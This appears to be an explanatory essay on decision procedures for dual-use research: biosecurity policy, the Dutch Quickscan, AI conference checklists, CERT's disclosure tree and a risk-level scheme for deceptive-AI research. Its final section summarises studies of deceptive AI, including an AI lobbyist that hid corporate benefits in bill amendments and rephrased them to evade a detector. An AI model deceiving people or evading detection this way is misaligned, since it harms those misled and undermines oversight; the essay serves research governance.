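# Formal decision procedures for researchers who make dangerous dual-use discoveries

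## What is a dual-use discovery, and what does its finder have to decide?

A dual-use discovery is a finding, method or tool that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Researchers have argued over how to handle such discoveries for at least half a century. In 1974, soon after biologists first copied recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) in bacteria, scientists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California then concluded that the work should continue under strict guidelines (*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, 2025, by staff of the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND). Biologists, computer-security specialists and, more recently, AI researchers have since written formal procedures for people who make such discoveries. These question lists, flowcharts,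 danger levels and scoring grids are meant to lead from facts about a finding to a decision about it.

### Dual use, research of concern and information hazards

Dual use is the broadest term. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of AI risks written for governments, applies it to research that can help in fields such as medicine but could also be misused, for instance to develop biological or chemical weapons. Gene synthesis is one example. Firms that make genes to order supply medical researchers and drug developers, and Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, points out that the same service could make it quicker for someone to obtain a pathogen. She adds that the skills and equipment needed to make a biological weapon are largely those that medicine and agriculture need, so governments cannot put them off limits.

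Most knowledge could serve some harmful end, so policymakers in the life sciences added a threshold to make the "dual-use" label more selective. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research of concern as life-science research that can be reasonably anticipated to produce results that somebody could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably anticipated" means that people with the relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A 2024 paper on bovine H5N1 influenza, which the RAND group cites as a recent cause of debate, reports this kind of finding. It identifies which mutations switch the virus from recognising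 bird receptors to recognising human ones, which is useful both to people watching for dangerous strains and to anyone who wants to make one.

That definition no longer governs US funding. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it on 20 July 2026 with a different category, dangerous gain-of-function research. The category covers work with a biological agent if the work is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and could have significant negative consequences for society. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until the agency has its own requirements in place. The older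 term still appears in the literature, and the RAND group uses the 2024 wording almost unchanged to define what it calls an "information hazard of concern".

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher who set out the idea, Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, separates several ways in which the harm can travel:

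- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general notion that a competent reader can fill in alone. The mere demonstration that a nuclear bomb works was information of this sort.
- An *attention hazard* arises when someone points at a possibility that was public all along, since an adversary faces a vast number of options and gains from knowing which are worth trying.

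Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, gives an example of the last of these in its notes on the subject. For a long time, anyone could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but the poisonings happened all at once when the idea got publicity.

These terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. An experiment can be dangerous even if its results are never published, because a virus could escape from the laboratory. An essay that contains no new research can be an information hazard. Whether to do the work and whether to spread the results are therefore separate decisions, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to the other.

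### What the finder can choose

The finder can continue the work, stop it, or pause to think further about the risks. A finder who continues can still withhold the results. Nonlinear includes "develop but do not yet share" as a separate option, which suits a finder who needs more results to learn how serious the danger is.

The finder must also decide whom to tell. Telling no one creates no new risk of a leak, but it leaves the finder with no check on a judgement that may be wrong in either direction. A trusted colleague can provide that check, and an institution can bring in reviewers and overrule the finder if necessary. The finder may instead go to the people who can build defences, as is usual in computer security. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the software's maker first and the public after an agreed time. A government has powers that none of these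 have, but one expert consulted by the RAND group warned that it is very hard to control where information goes once a government has it, even on a "need-to-know" basis. Finally, the finder can tell everyone.

A finder can publish in full, publish with the method or data removed, release in stages with a review before each stage, or not publish at all. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They note that AI researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons, since few release a complete running system with every paper. The finder also has to decide how to present the result, because a headline about its misuse draws different readers than a dry methods paper.

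A finder who withholds a discovery can still publish it later, but cannot recall a paper that thousands have downloaded. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call this the "access ratchet", meaning that access to a technology widens and does not generally narrow again. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but in the meantime defenders cannot prepare for a threat they have not heard of, and other researchers lose the benefit of the discovery. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

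The US government has already made some of these decisions for biologists on federal grants. Under the 2026 policy, an investigator whose project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

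### Four kinds of procedure

The written procedures differ most clearly in what the user puts in and what comes out.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Answers to a fixed set of questions, usually without weights | A written record, often with a decision on whether someone else must review the work |
| Decision tree | Answers given one at a time, each fixing the next question | One recommended action |
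| Risk levels | Facts about what the finding could do, rated on several dimensions | A level, with a fixed bundle of safeguards |
| Scoring matrix | A likelihood score and a consequence score | A risk category, tied to limits on the research or its publication |

The opening form in the RAND framework works much like a checklist, with ten questions whose answers aren't added up. It typically takes under half an hour to complete. The researcher describes the information that causes concern, who could exploit it, how severe the harm might be, and what benefits the world would lose if the work stopped.

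Nonlinear summarises a decision tree for the finder. If the information has nothing to do with advanced technology or catastrophic risk, the finder need not worry. Otherwise the finder considers how large its effects could be and, if they are large, how many others have it or soon will. If the information is potent and rare, the information itself should be controlled. If many people already have it, it makes more sense to control its use, as governments do when they outlaw building a weapon whose principles are in textbooks.

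Risk levels come from the biosafety levels of microbiology, which run from 1, for agents not known to sicken healthy adults, to 4, for life-threatening agents with no available treatment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adapts the scheme to research on AI systems that deceive. It rates a project on five dimensions, including severity, reversibility and scale, and the worst rating determines which of four levels the project gets. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for data, with five tiers based on how much the pathogen data would add to the dangerous abilities of an AI model trained on them.

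In the second half of the RAND framework, users score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and look up the pair in a five-by-five matrix. In the group's worked example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 give "intermediate risk", and the recommendation is to continue the research but publish it without the methodology or the sensitive data.

The matrix is based on expected value, an older idea from decision theory. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If publishing a result would certainly save 20 lives and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 1,000 people, its expected value would be 20 minus 10, a gain of 10 lives. The RAND group describes its matrix as a coarse approximation of this sum and warns that the matrix is weakest for very unlikely, very grave events. When nobody can defend a probability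 at all, a condition known as deep uncertainty, the sum cannot be calculated even approximately.

Real documents mix these kinds of procedure. The RAND form is a checklist, but it contains a small decision tree, because a researcher who answers "no" to the first question can skip several others. It is more useful to look for the point at which somebody weighs harm against benefit. Whoever designs a decision tree does this in advance by deciding where the branches lead, while a checklist leaves it to whoever reads the answers. A matrix can look like a cost-benefit calculation even when it leaves out the benefits. Starace and colleagues rate only harms, as do the two scores used in the RAND grid. In the RAND process, the organisation's leadership considers benefits afterwards, when it reads the narrative answers beside the score.

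### How AI findings differ from pathogen research

Most of these procedures were developed for pathogens, and for a long time they could start from a list. The 2012 US policy covered 15 named agents and toxins (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The 2024 version expanded this to every agent on the federal select list and most of those in the two highest risk groups, but a researcher could still start by looking up a name. In 2026 the US government announced a shift from lists to a "risk-based approach". Its definition still starts from a biological agent and a set of outcomes, and the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

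AI research has no agreed list of dangerous agents. Starace and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act exempts research before a product reaches the market, and they know of no established framework for the study of deceptive systems. Ovadya and Whittlestone give several reasons why a list would be hard to write. A field's ordinary goal may itself be usable as a weapon. For example, a program that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them. Progress also often comes in small steps, none of which is obviously the dangerous one, and the results of two harmless papers may be dangerous when combined.

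A dangerous program is also easier to reproduce than a dangerous biology or chemistry experiment. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a main safeguard against misuse in those fields has been tacit knowledge, the unwritten laboratory skill that takes years to acquire, together with monitoring of materials. Someone who read a pathogen paper still had to make the experiment work, whereas a program can be used without that skill and copied for almost nothing. The difference is one of degree, because a genome can also be copied as a file, laboratories can now build some viruses from scratch, and training a large AI model takes hardware that few people own.

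An AI finding can also take several forms. It may be an idea, code, or trained weights, the numbers that a model has learned and that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. Ovadya and Whittlestone link each form to the people it helps. Finished software helps people with little skill or only a weak motive; models, training data and code help those with some technical ability; and attention to an idea helps adversaries who had not thought of it. In their example, researchers could produce fairly good synthetic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone generate them. Makers of fake accounts had no effortless substitute for stolen photographs until then. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression on video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. The two cases suggest that withholding the finished tool can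 delay misuse, but they are weaker evidence about a finding whose whole value is the idea.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a small team of AI researchers finds a change to the training method that lets them produce a model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute (the amount of calculation). If cost is proportional to compute, a training run that used to cost $10 million now costs $1 million. The team doesn't know whether a rival group is close to the same result. The deadline for a major conference is nine days away.

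The finding is plainly dual-use. University groups could train models they could never afford before, but so could people with bad intentions and modest budgets. A rich company could put the savings into a more capable model, sooner than anyone had planned for. No dangerous-agents policy applies, because there is no biological agent. Applying the "little or no modification" test by analogy doesn't settle much either, because the training change harms nobody by itself but makes both good and bad models cheaper to train.

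The team has fewer useful options than the general list suggests. Holding back the code achieves little if a competent reader could rebuild it from a paragraph of description. If the team publishes only the result, every laboratory still learns that a tenfold saving is possible, which is Bostrom's point about the bomb. Coordinated disclosure fits badly because no software maker can patch a fall in the cost of training, though a few weeks' warning might help people who work on safeguards. The choice then depends largely on whether the rival really is a week behind. If it is, staying silent delays the discovery's release by only a week, and the team loses the credit. If the rumour is wrong, publishing would reveal something that might otherwise have stayed unknown for years.

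## What do dual-use checklists ask, and do they change what researchers do?

Many of the questions in later dual-use checklists come from a list of seven kinds of experiment that a US National Research Council committee drew up for *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report on how to keep terrorists and hostile states from exploiting biology. The seven are experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the hosts it can infect, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss any such experiment before it began or, failing that, before anyone published it in full detail.

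Researchers who worked with recombinant DNA already submitted their plans to a local biosafety committee. The report proposed that they also state on the submission form whether, in their own judgement, the project fell under one of the seven headings. The committee would then weigh the project's benefits against its dangers, and either clear it or pass it to a national body. The report recommended reviewing projects this early because results have often spread through conference talks and private contacts by the time a paper reaches a journal. It covered only microbes and predicted that the list would need widening.

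### The Dutch Quickscan

In *Dual-Use Quickscan* (2021), Vennis, Schaap and colleagues at the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, part of the country's public health institute, turned this sort of list into a web form that a researcher can fill in alone. They collected 22 sources, including the 2004 report and guidance from several governments, extracted the questions and grouped them by theme. A team of biorisk experts kept only the most important points and rewrote them as yes/no questions, each with an explanation and examples from published papers. A second group, from universities, industry and government, then looked for gaps, unnecessary themes and unclear wording. The final version has 15 questions.

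The questions fall under three themes. Going by their wording, the first 11 concern the biological agent. Most of these are based on the seven experiments. Question 12 covers knowledge and technology, and asks whether it is likely that others could use what the project produces for malicious purposes. Questions 13 to 15 cover the consequences of misuse for ecology, the economy and society.

| Kind of experiment in the 2004 report | Example given there | Closest Quickscan question |
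|---|---|---|
| Makes a vaccine ineffective | Vaccine-resistant smallpox | 7, on resistance to prevention or treatment |
| Gives resistance to useful drugs | Antibiotic-resistant anthrax bacteria | 7 |
| Increases virulence | A toxin gene added to anthrax bacteria | 3, on virulence |
| Increases transmissibility | A disease that its carriers pass on more easily | 5, on transmissibility |
| Changes the host range | An animal disease that becomes able to infect people | 2, on host range |
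| Evades diagnosis or detection | Gene sequences that standard tests miss | 9, on detection and diagnosis |
| Enables weaponisation | Synthesis of smallpox virus | 4, 10 and 11, on stability, reconstruction and harmful effects |

A researcher answers each question with yes, no or unknown. If all 15 answers are no, dual-use potential is unlikely, though Vennis and colleagues do not rule it out. If any answer is yes or unknown, the researcher goes to a Biorisk Management Advisor, typically a biological safety officer or someone in a similar post. The two may then assess the risk and write a mitigation plan together. If they can't agree on a solution, they can take the case to a committee of the institute. Vennis and colleagues recommend the form for grant applications, after a major change or an unexpected result, and before publication, because the right answers can change as the work proceeds.

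This rule flags a lot of research. Question 1 is whether the project involves a high-risk pathogen, so a laboratory that studies one will answer yes for every experiment. The published examples for question 11 include a 1997 paper on porous particles for inhaled medicines, so a medical advance can also get a yes.

### How many harmless projects would it flag?

The form's 15 questions could flag many harmless projects even if researchers rarely answer any one of them wrongly. Suppose researchers with harmless projects wrongly answer yes to each question 5% of the time, and mistakes on different questions are independent. The chance of answering all 15 correctly is then 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46, so the form would flag 54% of harmless projects. If researchers also answered "unknown" to each question 5% of the time, it would flag 79%.

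Most flags would then be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 projects are dangerous and the form flags all 10, it would also flag 531 of the 990 harmless ones, so a flagged project would have only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. To keep false alarms to 5% of harmless projects, researchers could mistakenly answer yes to only about one question in 300.

Real answers are unlikely to be independent. Nervous researchers will say yes to many questions, while confident ones will say yes to very few, and questions 13 to 15 share most of their wording. When mistakes cluster, harmless projects still average 0.75 mistaken yeses each, but fewer projects have any. If all 15 answers always went wrong together, the form would flag 5% of harmless projects, each with 15 mistaken yeses. If answers went wrong together within each theme but independently between themes, it would flag 14%.

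Clustering also makes a long list less useful as a safeguard. The list is long so that a researcher who overlooks a danger at one question may notice it at the next. Suppose three questions apply to a dangerous project and the researcher misses each one 20% of the time. The researcher will miss all three less than 1% of the time if the misses are independent, but 20% of the time if one blind spot explains them all. Clustering also weakens the guidance from Vennis and colleagues that more yeses make dual-use characteristics more likely, because five yeses may all reflect a single fact.

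The 5% is only an assumption, and the tool's own records can't supply a better number. For security reasons, the website keeps no answers.

### A checklist for language research

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) wrote a dual-use checklist for natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They first ran an anonymous online survey of people in the field from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey.

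Among those 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. The most common answers to how they prevented misuse of their work were that they took no steps (31.8%) and that they chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse (22.7%). Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

These numbers are rough because a single respondent changes most of them by two percentage points. Nearly all respondents worked in Europe or North America. Kaffee and colleagues point out that people interested in the topic of misuse were more likely to finish the survey, so the share of the whole field that takes no steps may well be higher.

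The respondents listed harms that could come from the tasks they worked on, and the team turned the most widely applicable ones into questions. It left out crime as too broad and plagiarism as too specific. In shortened form, the checklist runs:

- C1: Did you state the intended use of what you created?
- C2 to C5: Can it serve surveillance, military purposes, the oppression of a group, or deliberate manipulation such as disinformation?
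- C6: Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse?
- C7: Has your institution given you ethics training that covers misuse?
- C8: Did your institution's ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it?

Unlike the Quickscan, this list has no rule that connects answers to actions, so no combination of answers obliges the researcher to talk to anybody. Counting the yeses would be meaningless, because a yes is reassuring for C1 and C6 to C8 but worrying for C2 to C5. Kaffee and colleagues wanted conferences to add the questions to their existing forms so that readers of a paper could see what its authors had considered.

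### What conferences ask now

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a statement of broader impact with every paper in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist a year later. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist before review, according to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025). Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of justification. One question is whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. Under the guidance reprinted in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), authors should consider misuse and point out any direct path to a harmful application. They may also discuss remedies such as gated release, where only approved users get a model.

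Answering no is generally not a reason to reject a paper. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answered no to the impacts question, explaining that it had briefly discussed a benefit, less "p-hacking" (reworking an analysis until the result looks significant), but had not addressed any negative impacts.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language research, has a similar form. Its peer-review service, ACL Rolling Review, requires all authors to say whether they discussed potential risks of their work. Kaffee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing checklists did not yet cover dual use. The current ACL guidance does mention it, but uses the term more broadly. Kaffee and colleagues count only the deliberate, malicious reuse of work done without harmful intent,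 while the ACL also includes harm from systems that work as planned or make mistakes.

The question on both forms covers what researchers wrote about risk, not what they decided to do about it. A team can therefore add a paragraph on misuse, answer yes and still release everything.

### The cheaper training method on both lists

The invented AI team has a way to cut training compute tenfold, a possible rival and nine days until its deadline. Eleven of the Quickscan's questions concern a biological agent, which the team doesn't have, and the form has no "not applicable" option. Question 12 does apply, and an honest answer is yes or at least unknown. Questions 13 to 15 don't apply, though they first appear to, because they concern misuse of "the modified biological agent or the knowledge thereof". The team ends up with 14 noes and one yes, which is enough to send it to a Biorisk Management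 Advisor. AI groups don't normally have one, and the advisor would know little about training costs.

Some of the biological questions have a counterpart in AI. If a regulator uses compute as a sign that a model needs scrutiny, a method that needs a tenth of the compute could let a developer build the same model unnoticed, much as an altered gene sequence can hide a pathogen from a test. The questions about host range and absorption have no obvious equivalent.

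The team can answer C1 on the Kaffee list in one sentence. The answer to each of C2 to C5 is yes, because cheaper training helps anyone who wants to build a model for surveillance or propaganda. The answers would be the same for a faster chip or a better programming library, so they don't distinguish this finding from ordinary progress. The questions also concern artefacts (code, data and models), but this team's main problem is the idea itself. C6 to C8 depend on the institution, and an ethics board that normally reviews studies with human participants is unlikely to rule on a training method in nine days.

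Neither list has a question about how large the saving is, whether the rival will publish anyway, who could prepare if warned, or what universities would lose if the team kept quiet. The team's choice depends mostly on these facts.

The conference forms don't fit this case any better. ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to a harmful use. A method that makes every model cheaper has many such paths, but none is especially direct, so the team could defend either discussing the risks or leaving them out.

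### Evidence on behaviour

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomised experiment on a related question. The participants, 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. For each of 11 short scenarios, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. About half, picked at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

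The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among students or professionals, and excluding the two students who had barely looked at the page did not change this. But the experiment could have missed an effect. In the scenario on collecting user data, 28% of students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance with about 30 people in each group. In another scenario, nearly all the students gave the same answer with or without the code, which left little room for it to help. The comparison group had also read an appeal to ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to such an appeal. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Of the eight earlier studies of codes in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer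 unethical decisions and two found no significant effect.

Students who recognised a real case in one scenario did answer differently. The scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to detect inspections and pollute less during them. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and the students who did not mention it were more willing to. This comparison was not randomised, so the students who knew the story may have differed in other ways. But if concrete cases do influence people more than principles, the published examples beside each Quickscan question may be its most useful part.

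Studies of conference requirements are closer to real research, though most of them measure what researchers write rather than what they do. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 impact statements from NeurIPS 2020. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, for instance with "not applicable", as did 25% of theoretical papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337. Authors seem to have written more readily about benefits than harms, since synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Some authors examined the ethical problems of their work thoroughly, which Ashurst and colleagues take as a sign that the requirement can prompt reflection.

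For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read a sample of the same statements. They recorded how specific and certain researchers were about the consequences of their work, and what those researchers recommended to prevent harm. Neither study can show whether anyone changed a project because they had to write a statement.

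More recent evidence on checklists is discouraging. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the public forms from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks. When authors answered no to a question and had to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer or left the space empty. About 6% of the forms contained contradictions between a main question and its sub-questions.

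Word count is a crude measure of how much thought went into an answer. "Not applicable to our work" may be a complete answer about a dataset licence when a paper uses no dataset, and an author who left risks out of the paper may still have considered them. The contradictions are harder to excuse. Authors also have a reason to tick yes even when it is untrue. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates and that some authors had given the same answer to every item.

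Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, came closer to measuring what researchers do. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. The team traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and then resubmitted elsewhere, and compared the old and new versions on the point the reviewer raised. In 217 papers the authors changed nothing relevant, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. In the remaining 76, or 17%, they changed methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, adding safety evaluations or altering how they released data.

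The 17% could overstate or understate the effect of flags. It could be too high because the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, and some authors might have made the changes anyway. It could be too low because the sample leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, as well as flagged papers that ICLR accepted. In addition, many of the flags concerned fairness or privacy, where the remedy is often more obvious than for misuse.

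Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected and those reviewers no longer had a say. The team invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three agreed. One of them described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a dual-use checklist. Vennis and colleagues had experts judge the content and usability of the Quickscan, and Kaffee and colleagues built their checklist from a survey, but neither team reports comparing projects that used the form with projects that didn't. A simple trial would give the form to a random half of the research groups at several institutes, then count changes to experiments and release plans. But dangerous projects are so rare that most of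 the recorded changes would be in harmless ones, where a change may be a loss.

### Checklists as the start of a conversation

People who write checklists can answer much of this criticism by saying that checklists are meant to prompt discussion. Vennis and colleagues call the Quickscan a starting point for discussion, Kaffee and colleagues write that checklists "should not be the end-goal", and ACL Rolling Review describes its form as a point of reflection. If that is the aim, it hardly matters that 14 questions miss a new training method, as long as one of them leads the team to someone who can help. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary meeting, but Vennis and colleagues expect the adviser to call a meeting only in some cases.

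The reply applies best to the Quickscan, because that form comes with a person to talk to. The Kaffee list comes with no such person, and 14% of the survey's respondents said they had no access to institutional support for dual-use concerns. Conference forms reach reviewers, but only after researchers have finished most of the work. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an ethics review before the full paper. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) more modestly proposes collecting the ethics statement with the abstract, a week earlier. It also criticises NeurIPS for a "long and tedious checklist" that makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

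Some evidence suggests that early discussion can change researchers' plans. Bernstein and colleagues tested a board that reviewed research proposals for their effects on society, including misuse. According to Kaffee and colleagues, Bernstein's team found that the board influenced the proposals. This is better evidence for the discussion than for the form that leads to it.

When a checklist is used to start conversations, a mistaken yes wastes an hour, although an adviser who sees some 50 harmless projects for every dangerous one, as in the calculation above, may stop paying close attention. A mistaken no is much more serious because the conversation may never happen, and the researchers most likely to make that mistake are those who have never thought about misuse, the people the checklist is supposed to help. Surgical checklists, which partly inspired the Kaffee list, largely avoid this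 problem because a team can see whether somebody has done a step, whereas a question about misuse requires a forecast. Vennis and colleagues partly address the problem by having researchers pass their completed forms to the adviser, who can then question a no.

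## How do decision trees and risk levels turn answers into actions?

Decision trees and risk levels have rules that connect answers to actions, which the Kaffee list lacks. Two people who give the same answers about a discovery will therefore get the same instruction. The quality of that instruction depends on which questions the designer included and which discoveries they had in mind.

### A tree for publishing software flaws

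The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who find software flaws reach the companies that can fix them. Its Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a family of decision trees for handling these flaws. Suppliers, who write the fixes, have one tree, organisations that install the fixes have another, and coordinators such as CERT/CC have their own. Coordinators answer three questions in one of their trees to decide whether to publish a notice about a flaw.

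| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Supplier involvement | *Fix ready*; *cooperative* (the supplier is working on a fix); *uncooperative or unresponsive* (the supplier has refused, hasn't replied or no longer exists) |
| Exploitation | *None*; *public proof of concept* (anyone can find out how to attack); *active* (attackers are using the flaw) |
| Public value added | *Precedence* (the notice would be the first public information); *ampliative* (it would add detail, correct errors or draw attention); *limited* (good information is already easy to find) |

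The tree has three questions with three possible answers each, which makes 27 paths. Each path ends in either "publish" or "don't publish".

Suppose somebody reports a flaw in a home router whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The coordinator takes the "uncooperative or unresponsive" branch. Criminals are already using the flaw to break into these routers, so the next answer is "active". Nobody has described the flaw in public, so the last answer is "precedence". This path ends in "publish". Attackers already know about the flaw, no repair is coming, and owners who read the notice can at least unplug the router.

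Now suppose the flaw is in an office program. The supplier has released a repair ("fix ready"). There is no sign of an attack and no public description of how to carry one out ("none"). The supplier and several security firms have already published clear notices ("limited"). This path ends in "don't publish", because users would learn nothing new from another notice.

Each question is a proxy for part of the trade-off between harm and benefit. The supplier's involvement indicates what waiting could gain, exploitation indicates how much protection secrecy still offers, and public value added is what readers would learn. The questions leave out how much damage the flaw could do, which coordinators consider earlier, in a separate tree for deciding whether to take on the case.

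Short trees also limit disagreement between users. If two coordinators have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of three answers, they follow the same path 73% of the time. They agree on the action more often, because many paths lead to the same action. When they disagree, they can find the question they answered differently and look for more evidence on it. They can also go through the tree again when the facts change, for instance when the first attack is reported.

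### Deception Research Levels

Risk levels turn the answers into a set of safeguards instead of a yes or no. Starace and colleagues propose a three-stage scheme for research on deceptive AI, called Deception Research Levels.

The first stage checks whether the scheme applies, which it does only if the system under study deceives somebody. A system deceives when it intentionally causes a target to accept something false but does not itself operate as though that thing were true. "Intentionally" refers to the system's behaviour and design, so a rater doesn't need to know whether an AI has beliefs. A system can deceive with true statements, but honest mistakes don't count as deception, and neither does persuasion by a system that operates as though its claims are true.

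In the second stage, the rater gives the research a score from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- *Pillar implication* is the number of ethical principles that misuse could violate, out of five: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (being able to understand a system and hold someone responsible for it).
- *Severity* is how bad the worst case would be, however unlikely. It runs from inconvenience to irreversible or cascading harm.
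- *Reversibility* runs from harm that somebody can correct at once to harm that nobody can undo.
- *Scale* runs from one person to a whole society.
- *Vulnerability* is the extent to which misuse would fall on people less able to protect themselves, such as children or people in crisis.

In the third stage, the highest of the five scores becomes the level. Every level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more.

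| Level | Safeguards added |
|---|---|
| 1, minimal risk | Ethics approval, consent from any human participants, a written description of how the deception works and why the team built it, disclosure in the paper |
| 2, moderate risk | An isolated code repository with access logs, only general implementation details in publications, an explicit discussion of dual use |
| 3, high risk | Methods of detecting and countering the deception, developed alongside it; a named person responsible for compliance; monitoring and a kill switch; external review before publication |
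| 4, maximum risk | Access for named and vetted staff only, notice to a government body or regulator, a security audit by outsiders, redaction of critical details, monitoring for misuse after publication |

At level 4 the researchers should also consider not publishing at all.

Two of the eight case studies show how the scoring works. In the first, Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Starace's team gives this study 3 for pillar implication, 2 for severity, 2 for reversibility, 1 for scale and 2 for vulnerability. The highest score sets the level, so the study is at level 3, which would require Betley's group to develop a way of detecting the deception. Averaging the scores would have put the study at level 2, without that requirement.

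In the second study, Dogra and colleagues built an AI lobbyist that wrote amendments to real bills from the US Congress. Each amendment appeared public-spirited but secretly benefited a particular company. A second program tried to identify the company, and whenever it succeeded, the lobbyist rephrased the amendment. Human judges considered 82.6% of the hidden benefits substantial. The study's scores are 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3, and it is rated level 4, mainly because a law is hard to repeal and affects everyone.

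In four of the eight cases, all five scores are identical, so any sensible way of combining them would give the same level. The highest-dimension rule matters when a project's scores differ. It ensures that low scores on other dimensions don't offset a grave danger, but it also means that a single score that is too high can raise the level. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on every dimension and a rater scores each one a level too high 10% of the time, independently. The project then gets level 3 or above 41% of the time. Two such raters would agree on any one dimension 82% of the time but assign different levels 48% of the time.

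### Would two raters agree?

Nobody seems to have tested whether different raters would apply the scheme in the same way. Starace and colleagues scored the cases independently before comparing results, but they report no measure of agreement, and because they designed the scheme, they are more likely than other raters to interpret its terms alike. They say the extent of disagreement among other raters is unknown and call for a study in which independent raters classify the same papers.

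Their rating of their own project suggests where disagreement could arise. They built a computer-game character that infers what motivates a player and then gives misleading advice, nearly always using true statements. They rate it 2 on every dimension, because the character itself would need a lot of re-engineering to work outside the game. Yet they write that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context", and they define level 3 partly by mechanisms that are directly transferable and scalable. An outsider could therefore defend a 3, which would require the team to develop a means of detection too.

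For borderline cases, they suggest asking whether the mechanism works on artificial material, such as a card game, or on real material, such as legislation. This helps, but they drew the question from their experience of scoring the same eight cases, so it doesn't independently support the ratings.

### Capability instead of intent

Dogra and colleagues wanted to understand how language models deceive without lying, but their study still gets the highest risk level. Starace and colleagues accept this result, arguing that a review board can ask researchers about their motives, but those motives don't bind people who later use the published method. Biologists similarly classify a pathogen by what it can do to a host, so a laboratory that studies it for a vaccine needs the same containment as any other.

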